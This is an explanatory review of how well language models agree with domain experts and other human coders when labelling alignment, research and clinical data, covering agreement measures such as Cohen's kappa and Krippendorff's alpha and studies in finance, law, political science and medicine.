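# Where Language Models and Domain Experts Disagree as Annotators, and Why

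## How models came to label alignment data, and how agreement with experts is measured

Annotation means labelling data, such as by marking a message as abusive, scoring a medical answer for accuracy, or picking the better of two replies. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need a very large number of labels, above all for alignment training. This training turns a system that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful requests. Until late 2022, people supplied nearly all of these labels. Language models now supply many of them, including labels on medical, legal and moral questions where the natural person to ask is a domain expert, someone qualified by training or licence to judge the answer. How far a model can stand in for that expert depends on how often the two disagree and why.

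### Where labels enter training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, using a method that much later work builds on. Contractors first wrote examples of good answers, called demonstrations, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

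The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score r. Training adjusts r to make σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) as high as possible across the pairs, where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The researchers then trained the language model further to maximise r on 31,000 prompts without human labels. Any consistent error in the rankings therefore becomes a consistent error in the reward.

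More recent pipelines also use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging an answer. A model checks the answer against the rubric, and the resulting score is used directly as the reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the idea to efforts to extend reinforcement learning to prompts without clearly verifiable answers. One of its examples is a request for five museum artefacts, with a rubric that requires exactly five, each from a different culture.

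Labels also matter outside the training of the assistant. Safety classifiers such as Llama Guard learn from labelled examples to sort users' requests and models' answers into safe and unsafe. Evaluation needs labels too, because a person or a model has to judge whether the finished model's answers are good. Errors in these labels are the hardest to notice, because developers rely on evaluation to find errors.

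### How AI feedback replaced part of the human work

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, replaced human preference pairs for harmlessness with pairs labelled by a model, but kept human pairs for helpfulness. The team wrote roughly ten principles in plain language. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers to harmful requests using a principle drawn at random, and the rewritten answers became the demonstrations for training. To produce the preference pairs, a model then compared two answers to the same prompt and chose the one that better fitted a principle. Training on such choices is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a term that now covers training on almost any preferences or scores that a model has produced.

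*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes the method as substituting the probability that a model prefers an answer for the probability that a person does. The method's success then depends on how closely the two probabilities match and how the model's bias affects later training. Early evidence on the match was encouraging, but it concerned crowd workers. Bai and colleagues tested models on 438 comparisons and concluded that large ones might already be approaching crowd workers' performance at identifying harm. Crowd workers also compared the finished assistants. Neither test addressed whether a model could replace a psychiatrist or a lawyer.

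Price also explains much of the shift to model labelling. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a preference label cost $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person, and noted that the estimate left out the cost of training annotators and the higher price of experts. The gap has since grown. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimated about $1.30 for a human preference label, based on crowd workers' pay, and one to two cents for a synthetic example, including the cost of generating the conversation. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human-labelled examples or between 51,000 and 98,000 synthetic ones.

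The ratio is far larger for experts. Recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, a label that takes an attorney six minutes costs $40, more than two thousand times the price of a model's label. The laboratories still hire experts, and much of the work is writing ideal answers and the criteria for grading them. Mercor, which supplies such professionals, says that about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026).

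Lambert's textbook gives the rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while synthetic preference data has little noise but a lot of bias. This matters because averaging over many labels reduces noise but not bias. The psychiatrists described below are a reason to doubt that the claim about human data holds for experts.

### Who is labelling, and in what role

The "humans" in a labelling study may be crowd workers, trained annotators or domain experts. Crowd workers take short tasks from an online marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and usually need no qualification in the subject. Trained annotators have passed some screening and learned one set of instructions. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, hired about 40 contractors using a screening test, onboarded them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Domain experts bring knowledge that the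 instructions do not contain, such as how a given dose affects a patient with kidney disease. A model that matches crowd workers may not match experts, so when a study reports "human agreement" without describing the humans, readers cannot tell which group the model was compared with.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of multilingual research, distinguishes annotator-oriented uses, where a model produces labels for later analysis or training, from evaluator-oriented uses, where it assesses the output of another system or process. From here on, a model annotator is any language model that assigns labels to data, and a model judge is a model annotator that scores, compares or checks another system's output. A model annotator that mislabels a set of court decisions produces a flawed dataset. A model judge with the same weakness can lead researchers to the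 wrong conclusion about which system is better or, when its scores serve as reward, push a system in training towards the wrong behaviour. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, add that developers may use closely related models to generate data, train on it and test the result, so the same bias can pass through every stage.

### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to understand and easy to inflate, because two annotators who both say "safe" most of the time will agree often whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

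κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of annotators and for both categories and ordered scales, and a value below zero suggests systematic disagreement. Gwet's AC has the same form as kappa, but its estimate of chance agreement shrinks when one label dominates. AC1 is the version for unordered categories.

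Agreement on numerical scores can be measured with the intraclass correlation or mean absolute error. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items, rather than from differences between the raters or from error. Mean absolute error is the average gap between two scores, in points on the scale. Macro F1 applies to categorical labels and treats one annotator as correct. For each label, it combines precision (the share of items given that label that should have it) with recall (the share of items that should have the label that received it). It then averages the results, giving rare labels the same weight as common ones.

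Suppose experts label 5 of 100 answers harmful and the rest safe. One model labels all 100 safe. Its labels match the experts' on 95 answers, but chance agreement is also 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so kappa is 0. Another model labels five answers harmful, including three of the experts' five. Its labels match the experts' on 96 answers. Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so kappa is 0.055 / 0.095, or about 0.58.

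| Measure | Model that calls everything safe | Model that flags five and catches three |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 95% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.58 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.02 | 0.58 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Macro F1 | 0.49 | 0.79 |

Harmful answers, dangerous drug interactions and similar cases are rare in most datasets, so skewed labels are close to the norm in safety work, and researchers disagree about how to handle them. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) uses kappa because most labels were expected to be negative. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) prefers AC1, on the ground that kappa falls sharply when labels are skewed. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa.

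The complaint about kappa has merit. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, ratings of the summaries' form matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. Nearly all the ratings fell in one category, so high agreement was expected by chance alone. When a label is very rare, a single judgment can also change kappa sharply. If the second model in the example had caught two harmful answers instead of three, its kappa would have dropped from 0.58 to 0.37.

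But AC1 gives 0.95 to a model that never flags anything, which seems worse if the purpose is to find harmful answers. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true labels are known. That is reasonable for arithmetic, but on expert questions the "true" label is usually just what the experts said, so the argument assumes the experts are right, which is in doubt. The most sensible practice is probably to report alpha, kappa and raw agreement together, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does. For rare harms, the number the model caught is also worth reporting.

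Even on less skewed data, the choice of measure affects how high agreement appears. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 model judges with human labels on MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired chatbot answers, and found about 85% agreement but a kappa of about 0.48. Correction for chance probably explains only part of that gap, since 85% agreement on two equally common labels with no ties would give a kappa of 0.70. The 85% also excludes comparisons that people called a tie, whereas kappa appears to include them.

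### Why the experts' own agreement comes first

Whether 76% agreement with an expert is good depends on how often experts agree with one another on the same items. Banerjee and colleagues give a small illustration, although their human annotators were two of the paper's authors, not domain experts. On 50 comparisons of helpfulness, the two people agreed 80% of the time, and the model judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time. On 50 comparisons of summaries, the people agreed only 60% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time. The judge's scores were similar on both tasks, but they were below human agreement on the first and above it on the second. With only 50 items per task, each figure could easily be off by ten points, so the results illustrate how to make the comparison but show little else.

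Agreement between a model and experts should also be measured in the same way as agreement among the experts. Many studies compare the model with a reference label, usually the majority vote of several experts, but compare the experts with one another individually. This makes the model look better than it is relative to the experts. Suppose three experts and a model each choose the correct one of two labels 80% of the time, independently of one another. Any two experts agree 68% of the time. The experts' majority label is correct about 90% of the time, so the model agrees with it 74% of the time and appears better than the experts, although it is equally accurate. Comparing each expert with the majority of the other experts is fairer, and formal replacement tests build on comparisons of this kind.

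Most major papers on training from human feedback give no statistics on human agreement in their methods sections, according to a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Ouyang and colleagues did report agreement of 72.6% among the contractors who produced their training data. Some studies report how often a model agrees with itself on repeated runs, but this is no substitute for measuring human agreement. Norman and colleagues found two model judges that repeated their verdicts almost perfectly while strongly favouring answers based on whether they came first or second.

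### Three readings of a disagreement

When a model and an expert label the same item differently, the model may be wrong, the expert may be wrong, or both labels may be defensible. Most studies treat the expert's label as the reference, so they start by assuming the model is wrong. This is often correct, as with the harmful answers that the models in the example missed.

But experts make mistakes. They get tired, misread items, or interpret a criterion differently from one another because the instructions define it too loosely. Chehbouni and colleagues criticize the practice of validating model judges by their correlation with people on these grounds. They describe twenty years of human evaluation of generated text in which researchers often gave vague definitions or none, and argue that closely matching such ratings proves little.

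The measures above all treat agreement as the goal, which is hardest to justify when both labels are acceptable. Jafari and colleagues asked three certified psychiatrists to score 360 chatbot answers to mental-health prompts, after a joint calibration session. The pooled intraclass correlation was 0.27, and anything under 0.40 is poor by a common guideline. On whether an answer was clear about the limits of an AI system, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 out of 5, reserving high marks for answers that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and was not presented as therapy. Both positions are defensible, and a model that applied either one would disagree with the other psychiatrist most of the time. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues more generally that preference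 judgments are subjective by nature and that merging them into one label discards information about where people differ.

Kappa falls by the same amount whichever interpretation is correct. To tell them apart, researchers need other evidence, such as a second round in which experts see both labels, or the reasons each side gave for its labels.

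## Models re-labelling data that people have coded

The cheapest way to compare a model with an expert is to reuse labels the expert has already produced. Researchers take a published dataset, give a model the written instructions for labelling it, and count how often the model's labels match the expert's. Social scientists call these instructions a codebook. It defines each label and explains how to apply it, often with examples and rules for borderline cases.

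This method needs little new work from experts, so it can cover many tasks at once. But it judges models against the old labels, and few studies check whether those labels are correct. Two research teams using the method have reached nearly opposite conclusions. One found that models fall well short of experts, and the other found that recent models and people are "observationally equivalent". The conclusions differ mostly because the teams compared the models with different things.

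### Expert labels in finance, law and biomedicine

Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?*, had four models re-label six datasets that experts had labelled. Averaged across the datasets, the best model, GPT-4o, matched the experts' labels on 67.8% of items, and the worst, GPT-3.5-Turbo, on 56.7%. They describe the models as around 35% behind human experts, which is roughly the share of items on which a model's label differed from the experts' label. That share equals the gap between models and experts only if an expert re-labelling the same items would match the original labels every time, which they did not check.

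*Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the same team's fuller follow-up test. It dropped one medical dataset and sampled 200 items from each of the other five, all of which had full guidelines and labels the experts had agreed on. The team tested four ordinary models and two reasoning models, which work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

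| Dataset | What the annotator decides | Labels | Four ordinary models, answering directly | o3-mini (reasoning) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFinD (finance) | How two named entities in a financial document are related | 22 | 59.0–67.5% | 71.5% | 73.0% |
| FOMC (finance) | Whether a sentence points to looser or tighter monetary policy | 3 | 63.0–71.5% | 73.0% | 74.0% |
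| CUAD (law) | Which type of contract clause a text is | 32 | 83.5–86.5% | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| FoDS (law) | What function a passage serves in a court decision | 7 | 43.0–47.0% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| CODA-19 (biomedicine) | What role a segment plays in a research abstract | 5 | 63.5–79.5% | 82.0% | 84.5% |

Neither the field of expertise nor the number of labels explains much of this pattern. The highest and lowest scores are both in law, about 40 points apart, and the models did better with 32 types of clause than with seven functions of a passage. On the biomedical task, the newer models scored well above the older ones, as one would expect if the models' ability limited their scores. On court decisions, however, all six models scored between 43% and 47%. One possible reason is that the experts' labels follow conventions that the guidelines do not state, in which case a model that understood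 the guidelines better would not score higher.

The team also tried three methods for raising the ordinary models' scores. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before answering, lowered all four models' average scores by 0.4 to 1.7 points. Self-refinement, in which a model reviews and revises its own draft, lowered the averages of the two models tested. Self-consistency, which takes the majority answer from five separate attempts, raised the same two averages by 0.2 and 0.7 points. In 2024 the same methods had added one or two points to GPT-4o's score. Tseng and colleagues suspect that models misread specialised guidelines, so that further reasoning starts from a mistake. That may be right, but on 200 items a change of 1.5 points is a net change of three labels, so the safest reading is that none of these methods made much difference.

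The paper also reports little benefit from using reasoning models. It compared each of them with the best ordinary model on each dataset, with and without chain-of-thought prompting. Only two of the 20 comparisons were statistically significant, both for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These tests probably understate the reasoning models' advantage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 72.9% and o3-mini 72.0%, against 68.7% for the best ordinary model answering directly, but the tests compared them with whichever ordinary model did best on each dataset. The samples were also too small to confirm modest gains. A five-point lead on the biomedical task, for example, gave a p-value of 0.11.

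Finally, the team had groups of three models discuss their labels. Each model labelled an item and gave its reasons. If the labels differed, each model received all the labels and reasons and labelled the item again, for up to two rounds. A majority vote settled any remaining disagreements. Accuracy rose on all five datasets, and discussion did better than a simple vote on the initial labels. Accuracy was still lower than the share of items on which at least one model had started with the right label, which the team treated as a ceiling.

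The court-decision task suggests why. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, whether the label was right or wrong. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs readily, sometimes abandoning correct ones. By the last round, the models agreed with one another almost perfectly on every dataset but still got many items wrong. Agreement that models reach by discussion is therefore weak evidence that a label is correct.

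Tseng and colleagues conclude that models cannot directly replace expert annotators. Their data show that models given only the guidelines often fail to reproduce expert consensus. But the study has no figure for agreement between experts, so the data do not show how often a single expert would reproduce that consensus.

### Fourteen tasks with a human baseline

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) built their study, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, around a non-expert human baseline. They chose one concept from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts at random from each study's material. Every task was a yes-or-no question, such as whether a campaign message attacks an opponent or whether a United Nations speech treats climate change as a security issue. Thirteen models, released between May 2024 (Mistral 7B) and April 2026 (GPT-5.5), labelled all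 the texts.

The three human coders were the paper's authors, PhD students trained in political science. They used the same codebooks as the models and worked separately. They had no practice round and did not discuss hard cases, because training would have given them information that the models lacked. They also compared each model with each person individually, because scoring a model against the majority vote inflates agreement. Using the majority label raised the models' agreement with people by 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha.

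Agreement among the three people varied enormously, from an alpha of 0.87 on negative campaigning to −0.02 on emotive language in parliament. The authors split the tasks into two groups of seven:

| | Agreement among people (alpha) | Agreement between models and people, all models except Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-reliability tasks | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Lower-reliability tasks | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

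On this evidence, models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, although the weakest models in the upper row are 0.14 below the human figure. In the lower row, agreement between models and people is higher than agreement among people, but part of that gap is probably an artefact of how the tasks were grouped. The rows group tasks by human agreement on the same 100 texts, so a task on which the three people happened to disagree unusually often was more likely to land in the lower row. This pulls down the human average more than the models'. Rare labels also lower alpha here. On four tasks with few positive cases, the people gave the same label more than 85% of the time and still had an alpha below 0.45.

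The study also included 165 crowd workers, who each labelled 20 texts from one task. Half of those texts were the ones the models had disagreed on most, and half were the ones they had disagreed on least. On these texts, the models' average alpha with the three authors was 0.33, compared with 0.20 for the crowd workers, and the models were closer to the authors on 11 of the 14 tasks. Beating crowd workers is therefore easier than matching attentive graduate students.

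### Texts that divide people also divide models

The models matched a person's labels more often on texts where the other two people agreed with each other. The study set aside each of the three people in turn, sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed, and measured how often the models matched the person set aside. On the higher-reliability tasks, the models did so on 89% of the texts where the other two people agreed and on 66% of those where they did not. On the lower-reliability tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%.

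The models also disagreed with one another more on texts where the three people disagreed. Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models answering yes, is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. It averaged about 0.08 on texts where the people were unanimous and about 0.25 where they were not.

Models have trouble with the same texts that people disagree about, so people's disagreements are not only random slips. Something about the texts or the rules must be responsible. In one speech, for example, a representative of the Maldives says that environmental degradation threatens the survival of the country's people. The codebook for climate security lists threats to a country's existence as a borderline case but does not specify which label such a case should get, so a careful reader could choose either.

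The numbers could also be explained by texts that have a definite answer only a specialist would recognise, which may divide graduate students and models alike. The researchers therefore recruited five specialists with doctorates, two for the climate task and three for a task on the fiscal conditions attached to World Bank loans. Each labelled the 20 texts that the crowd workers had seen for that task.

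| Share of identical labels | Texts on which models agreed most | Texts on which models agreed least |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist with specialist | 93% | 60% |
| Author with author | 93% | 60% |
| Specialist with model | 90% | 56% |
| Author with model | 96% | 58% |

Two people answering yes or no at random would agree half the time, so 60% agreement is poor. The specialists, too, disagreed on the texts that divided the models. This is the study's best evidence that many disagreements come from ambiguity rather than ignorance, but it rests on ten texts from each of two tasks. The specialists also worked from the study's short codebooks, so their disagreement may reflect vague rules more than ambiguous texts. Neither objection undermines the study's larger point that a model is not automatically wrong when it disagrees with one person's label.

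### What a clearer codebook changes

The codebooks were short because they had to be reconstructed. Few of the original studies had published their coding instructions, so the researchers had GPT-5.5 draft new ones from each article, with a definition of at most ten words and rules of at most ten words each. They then checked each draft against its article. This procedure makes 14 tasks comparable but can leave the instructions ambiguous. GPT-5.5 was also one of the models tested, so the wording may have suited models slightly better than people.

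Researchers revised a codebook to see how much it mattered. Coders used it to decide whether advice given to American presidents during Cold War crises concerned an adversary's politics or its military. Under the revised codebook, agreement among the three human coders rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models agreed with the human coders at an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64.

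Nakamura and colleagues say the revision added clearer definitions, more explicit rules and guidance for mixed cases. However, the two versions in their appendix have the same definition and rules, including a warning that mixed texts may be hard to code. The revised version adds four worked examples, two military and two political. Unless the appendix reproduces the wrong earlier version, the revision's effect came from these examples.

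The size of the human gain is also uncertain. The same three people labelled the same 100 texts a second time, using a codebook that one of them had written, so familiarity may have helped. The crowd workers provide a cleaner test, because the authors randomly assigned them to one version of the instructions or the other. Better instructions made these workers more consistent with each other, raising alpha from 0.05 to 0.36. There was less evidence that the instructions moved them towards the authors' reading, since their agreement with the three authors rose only from 60% to 66%, which was not statistically significant.

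Two of the weaker models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, got worse under the revised codebook. The study attributes this to weak models struggling to apply longer and more complex instructions consistently, but it did not test this explanation, and length cannot be the full explanation. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) gave increasingly detailed codebooks to four small models, including a Mistral model and a Qwen2.5 model of the same size. The task was to classify what one political actor does to another. Under its rules, announcing a hunger strike is a threat, holding one is a protest and ending one is a concession. Average macro F1 rose from 0.457 with label names alone to 0.574 with short definitions and 0.633 with examples and rules for hard cases, and all four models did best with the most detailed version.

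The same experiment suggests another reason a revision can backfire. When He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries without changing their wording, 21.2% of the labels changed. Models this sensitive to layout may respond to any rewriting for reasons unrelated to its meaning. In the Cold War task, the human labels also changed along with the codebook, so agreement could fall even if a model's labels stayed the same.

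How clear a codebook is can also depend on the model. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) revised a codebook on how politicians claim credit for European summits. One change, designed around Gemma's errors, raised Gemma's F1 on the targeted label by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029.

Tai and Li also offer a way to tell which of the three explanations fits a disagreement. For each common error, a reviewer reads five to ten of the affected texts alongside the codebook. If the written rule clearly supports the reference label, the model is wrong. If the rule clearly supports the model's label, or if similar texts have different reference labels, the problem is in the reference labels. If the rule doesn't settle which label is right, the codebook needs revision.

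Re-labelling published data with models has revealed both faulty codebook rules and faulty reference labels. In a dataset of political violence in Pakistan, the codebook defined assassination as an attempt to kill a specific person, but a faulty rule also applied the label whenever a body was found with bullet wounds. The same dataset had inconsistent reference labels. Some reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses were labelled as attacks on civilians, while nearly identical reports were labelled as attacks on combatants, so even a better model could not have matched them all.

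*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) found that models will confidently apply a wrong definition if given one. A rise in agreement after a codebook is revised therefore shows that the new rule is easier to follow, not that it captures the concept.

### How far "observationally equivalent" goes

Nakamura and colleagues use the phrase narrowly, to mean that models given only the same written rule as people agree with them about as often as people agree with one another, and have trouble with the same texts. They say that this is not a comparison with trained expert coders, and that a trained team would probably have agreed more. The human benchmark in this study was therefore probably easier to match than one set by experts.

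They checked the benchmark in the three studies where they could compare their own labels with the original annotators' labels, and they disagreed with those annotators no more than with each other. This is reassuring for negative campaigning, where all three of them gave the same label 99% of the time. But it means little for the Cold War task under the original codebook, where any two of them differed on 36% of the texts.

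A better check used three other datasets with codebooks that the original researchers had written. Two of these tasks had more than two labels, which partly addresses the objection that yes-or-no questions are too easy. One task was to sort sentences from British party manifestos into three categories. The six original coders had an average alpha of 0.45 with one another, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each had an alpha of about 0.44 with those coders.

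The most striking result came from the Pakistani violence data, which has 12 labels. The codebook was a version that Halterman and Keith (2024) had prepared for testing models in *Codebook LLMs*. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an alpha of 0.67 with the original labels and GPT-5.5 reached 0.64, while the three PhD students averaged 0.46. With a detailed codebook, the best models therefore agreed with the original coders more than attentive newcomers did. The result is weaker than it looks because some of the reference labels are inconsistent, as the militants' houses show, and because the dataset has been public for years and may have been in the models' training data.

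Shared error is harder to rule out. If the authors and the models all use the everyday meaning of a term where a specialist would use a technical one, they will agree with each other and be wrong. In the specialist check, on the texts where models agreed most, the models matched the authors 96% of the time and the specialists 90% of the time. Across 20 texts that difference is about one label, which is far too little to establish anything, though it is in the direction shared error would predict. Testing this properly would take many more texts on which the models are unanimous, labelled by specialists who have not seen the models' answers.

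Two annotators can also agree with an expert equally often but disagree in different ways. Suppose each differs from the expert on 15% of texts, one at random and the other always by saying yes where the expert says no. The second annotator's errors inflate every count of yes labels.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in the title: recent models can apply a written rule about as consistently as a careful person with general training who is new to the task. That comparison is relevant for many research projects, because the alternative to a model is a graduate assistant, but not for labels that require a physician or a lawyer.

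### Why the two verdicts differ

Newer models probably explain only a small part of the change between 2025 and 2026. Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, small models from 2024, were among the models whose agreement with people was close to the human level in the later study, but they are weaker than most of the models that fell short in the earlier one.

The standard of comparison matters much more. Tseng and colleagues scored models against settled labels, so every mismatch counted as a shortfall from expert performance. The 2026 data show how severe that rule is. Any two of the PhD students gave the same label on 81% of texts, averaged across the 14 tasks. If one student's labels were the answer key, the others would "trail human performance" by 19 points on average. How to judge the models' 73% in finance and law also depends on how often the experts would have matched their own consensus.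 If they would have matched it 95% of the time, 73% would be a serious failure, but if they would have matched it 75% of the time, it would be close to parity.

The people in the two studies also had different information. Experts who reach a consensus have usually trained together and argued over hard cases, and some of what they settle never gets into the codebook. Tai and Li cite an example from the research on credit-claiming. The original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but independent coders using the published codebook reached only about 0.43. A model given the codebook is in the same position as the independent coders. The earlier study tested whether it could reproduce the labels of people like the original coders, while the later one compared it with people who were also working from the text alone.

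The difference in the number of labels widens the gap further. Random guessing is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but less than 5% of the time on one with 22 equally common answers, so the raw percentages in the two studies are not comparable.

An experiment that gave the finance, law and biomedical guidelines to experts who took no part in the original work, and scored them against the consensus labels as the models were scored, could reconcile the findings. Tseng and colleagues considered recruiting new annotators but decided against it because the original experts were so highly selected that the comparison could be unfair. Without new experts, though, we can't tell how much of the 27-point shortfall is due to the models.

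### What re-labelling leaves out

Re-labelling studies only test judgments that someone has already reduced to a fixed list of labels. Much of an expert's skill lies in noticing what matters in a case, but whoever wrote the list has already decided that. Sorting contract clauses into 32 types, for example, doesn't test whether a model can spot the clause that nobody asked about, which a lawyer reviewing the contract has to do.

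These studies also tend to weigh all mistakes equally. Confusing an adverse drug reaction with a symptom of the disease may do far more harm than confusing the background of a research abstract with its purpose, but each would lower accuracy by the same amount.

A matching label also does not show that the model followed the rule, because it may have guessed from the label's name. He et al. tried to test this by attaching the familiar names to different definitions, and the models did poorly. However, some of the original names remained elsewhere in the instructions, so the result does not isolate the cause.

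Nakamura and colleagues suggest that, when texts remain ambiguous under any codebook, researchers report a range of results that counts those texts both ways. This is sensible for estimating how common something is in a large collection of texts, but it helps less when someone has to act on each label, as in medicine. In medicine, the claim that models and people struggle with the same cases also has to pass a harder test, which is whether models stay close to physicians on the cases where physicians agree.

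## Clinicians and models scoring the same medical texts

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 134 studies, 40% of them on clinical decision support. In a typical study, clinicians score a set of texts, such as summaries of patients' records or a chatbot's answers to patients, and a model scores the same texts on the same criteria. Published agreement between clinicians and models ranges from almost perfect to no better than chance.

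### Checking a text against a source

The best results come from tasks that give the judge something to compare the text with. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, tested a judge on 1,285 exchanges between 112 surgical patients at the Mayo Clinic and an AI assistant that answers questions about preparing for and recovering from a procedure. Two physicians separately gave each exchange one of four labels, based on whether the question fell within the assistant's remit and whether the assistant had handled it properly, then settled disagreements by discussion. The judge chose the physicians' label in 93.1% of exchanges (kappa 0.852).

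The judge worked under favourable conditions. Its prompt laid out the physicians' rubric as a decision tree, which the researchers had refined on 132 simulated questions, and it could consult approved clinical guidance. The judge and the assistant both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may share blind spots. The judge passed 35 of the 357 answers that physicians had marked incorrect, or 9.8%. It also rejected 50 answers that physicians had accepted, half of them for being incomplete or too general for the patient's question.

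Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, had models score summaries of patients' records with PDSQI-9, an instrument with nine criteria such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. On 40 test summaries, the scores from OpenAI's o3-mini had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with those of seven physicians. The model took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for a physician. On a second task involving summaries of patients' diagnoses, the correlation was 0.710.

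The 0.818 correlation compares the median of the physicians' scores with the median of seven model runs, and medians vary less than single scores. This form of the correlation measures consistency and ignores a constant difference in level, which matters here because o3-mini's scores typically matched the physicians' or were one point higher. Krippendorff's alpha, which counts such a difference as disagreement, was 0.677.

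*VeriFact* (2025) describes a system that checks each statement in a hospital summary against the patient's record. Three clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements to test it, according to *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026). For summaries written by a model, the system matched the clinicians' settled labels on 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of the single claims extracted from the text. Clinicians agreed with one another on 88.5% of such claims. The system therefore did about as well as a clinician, though being compared with settled labels gave it a slight advantage.

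The system did worse on summaries written by physicians, who sometimes mention things that the record does not contain. The system tends to mark these as unsupported. A fact-checking jury of models in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* also did well on a bounded task. Collaco and colleagues report a kappa of about 0.81 between the jury and a panel of physicians.

### Omissions are harder to judge than errors

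Models and experts agree less when they judge what a text leaves out. Diekmann and colleagues, as summarised by Genovese and colleagues, had five open models judge 1,080 answers to patients' questions. On average, the models matched the median label of three experts on 97.6% of answers for consistency with scientific consensus, 68.2% for missing content and 48.6% for empathy. One model matched the experts on 13% of answers for missing content.

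Heavily skewed labels probably inflate the 97.6%. But the researchers also wrote 35 plausible-sounding answers that contradicted scientific consensus, and the judges caught almost all of them, so models do seem able to spot false medical claims of this kind.

*Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of the skew by choosing 640 answers to eye-health questions so that about half contained errors, according to its model judge. The judge's ratings came from a vote among open models, which compared each answer with a reference answer. A senior ophthalmologist and a resident (a doctor still in specialist training) rated the same answers.

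| Criterion | Judge and ophthalmologist (kappa) | Judge and resident | Ophthalmologist and resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.788 | 0.745 | 0.664 |
| Empathy | 0.791 | 0.736 | 0.650 |
| Completeness | 0.436 | 0.471 | 0.572 |

On accuracy and empathy, the judge agreed with each doctor more than the doctors agreed with each other. However, the ophthalmologist had also prepared the reference answers, which gave the judge direct access to one rater's views on accuracy. On completeness, the doctors agreed with each other more than with the judge, even though the criterion was fairly narrow, covering only whether the answer addressed every medical question the patient had explicitly asked.

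Empathy was Diekmann's worst criterion but one of Bulla's best. Newer models may explain some of the difference, but the definition probably helped too. Bulla and colleagues reserved the top score for answers that explicitly acknowledged the patient's feelings, which a judge can check by looking for a sentence that does so. A criterion that sounds subjective can become easy to judge when its definition refers to something visible in the text.

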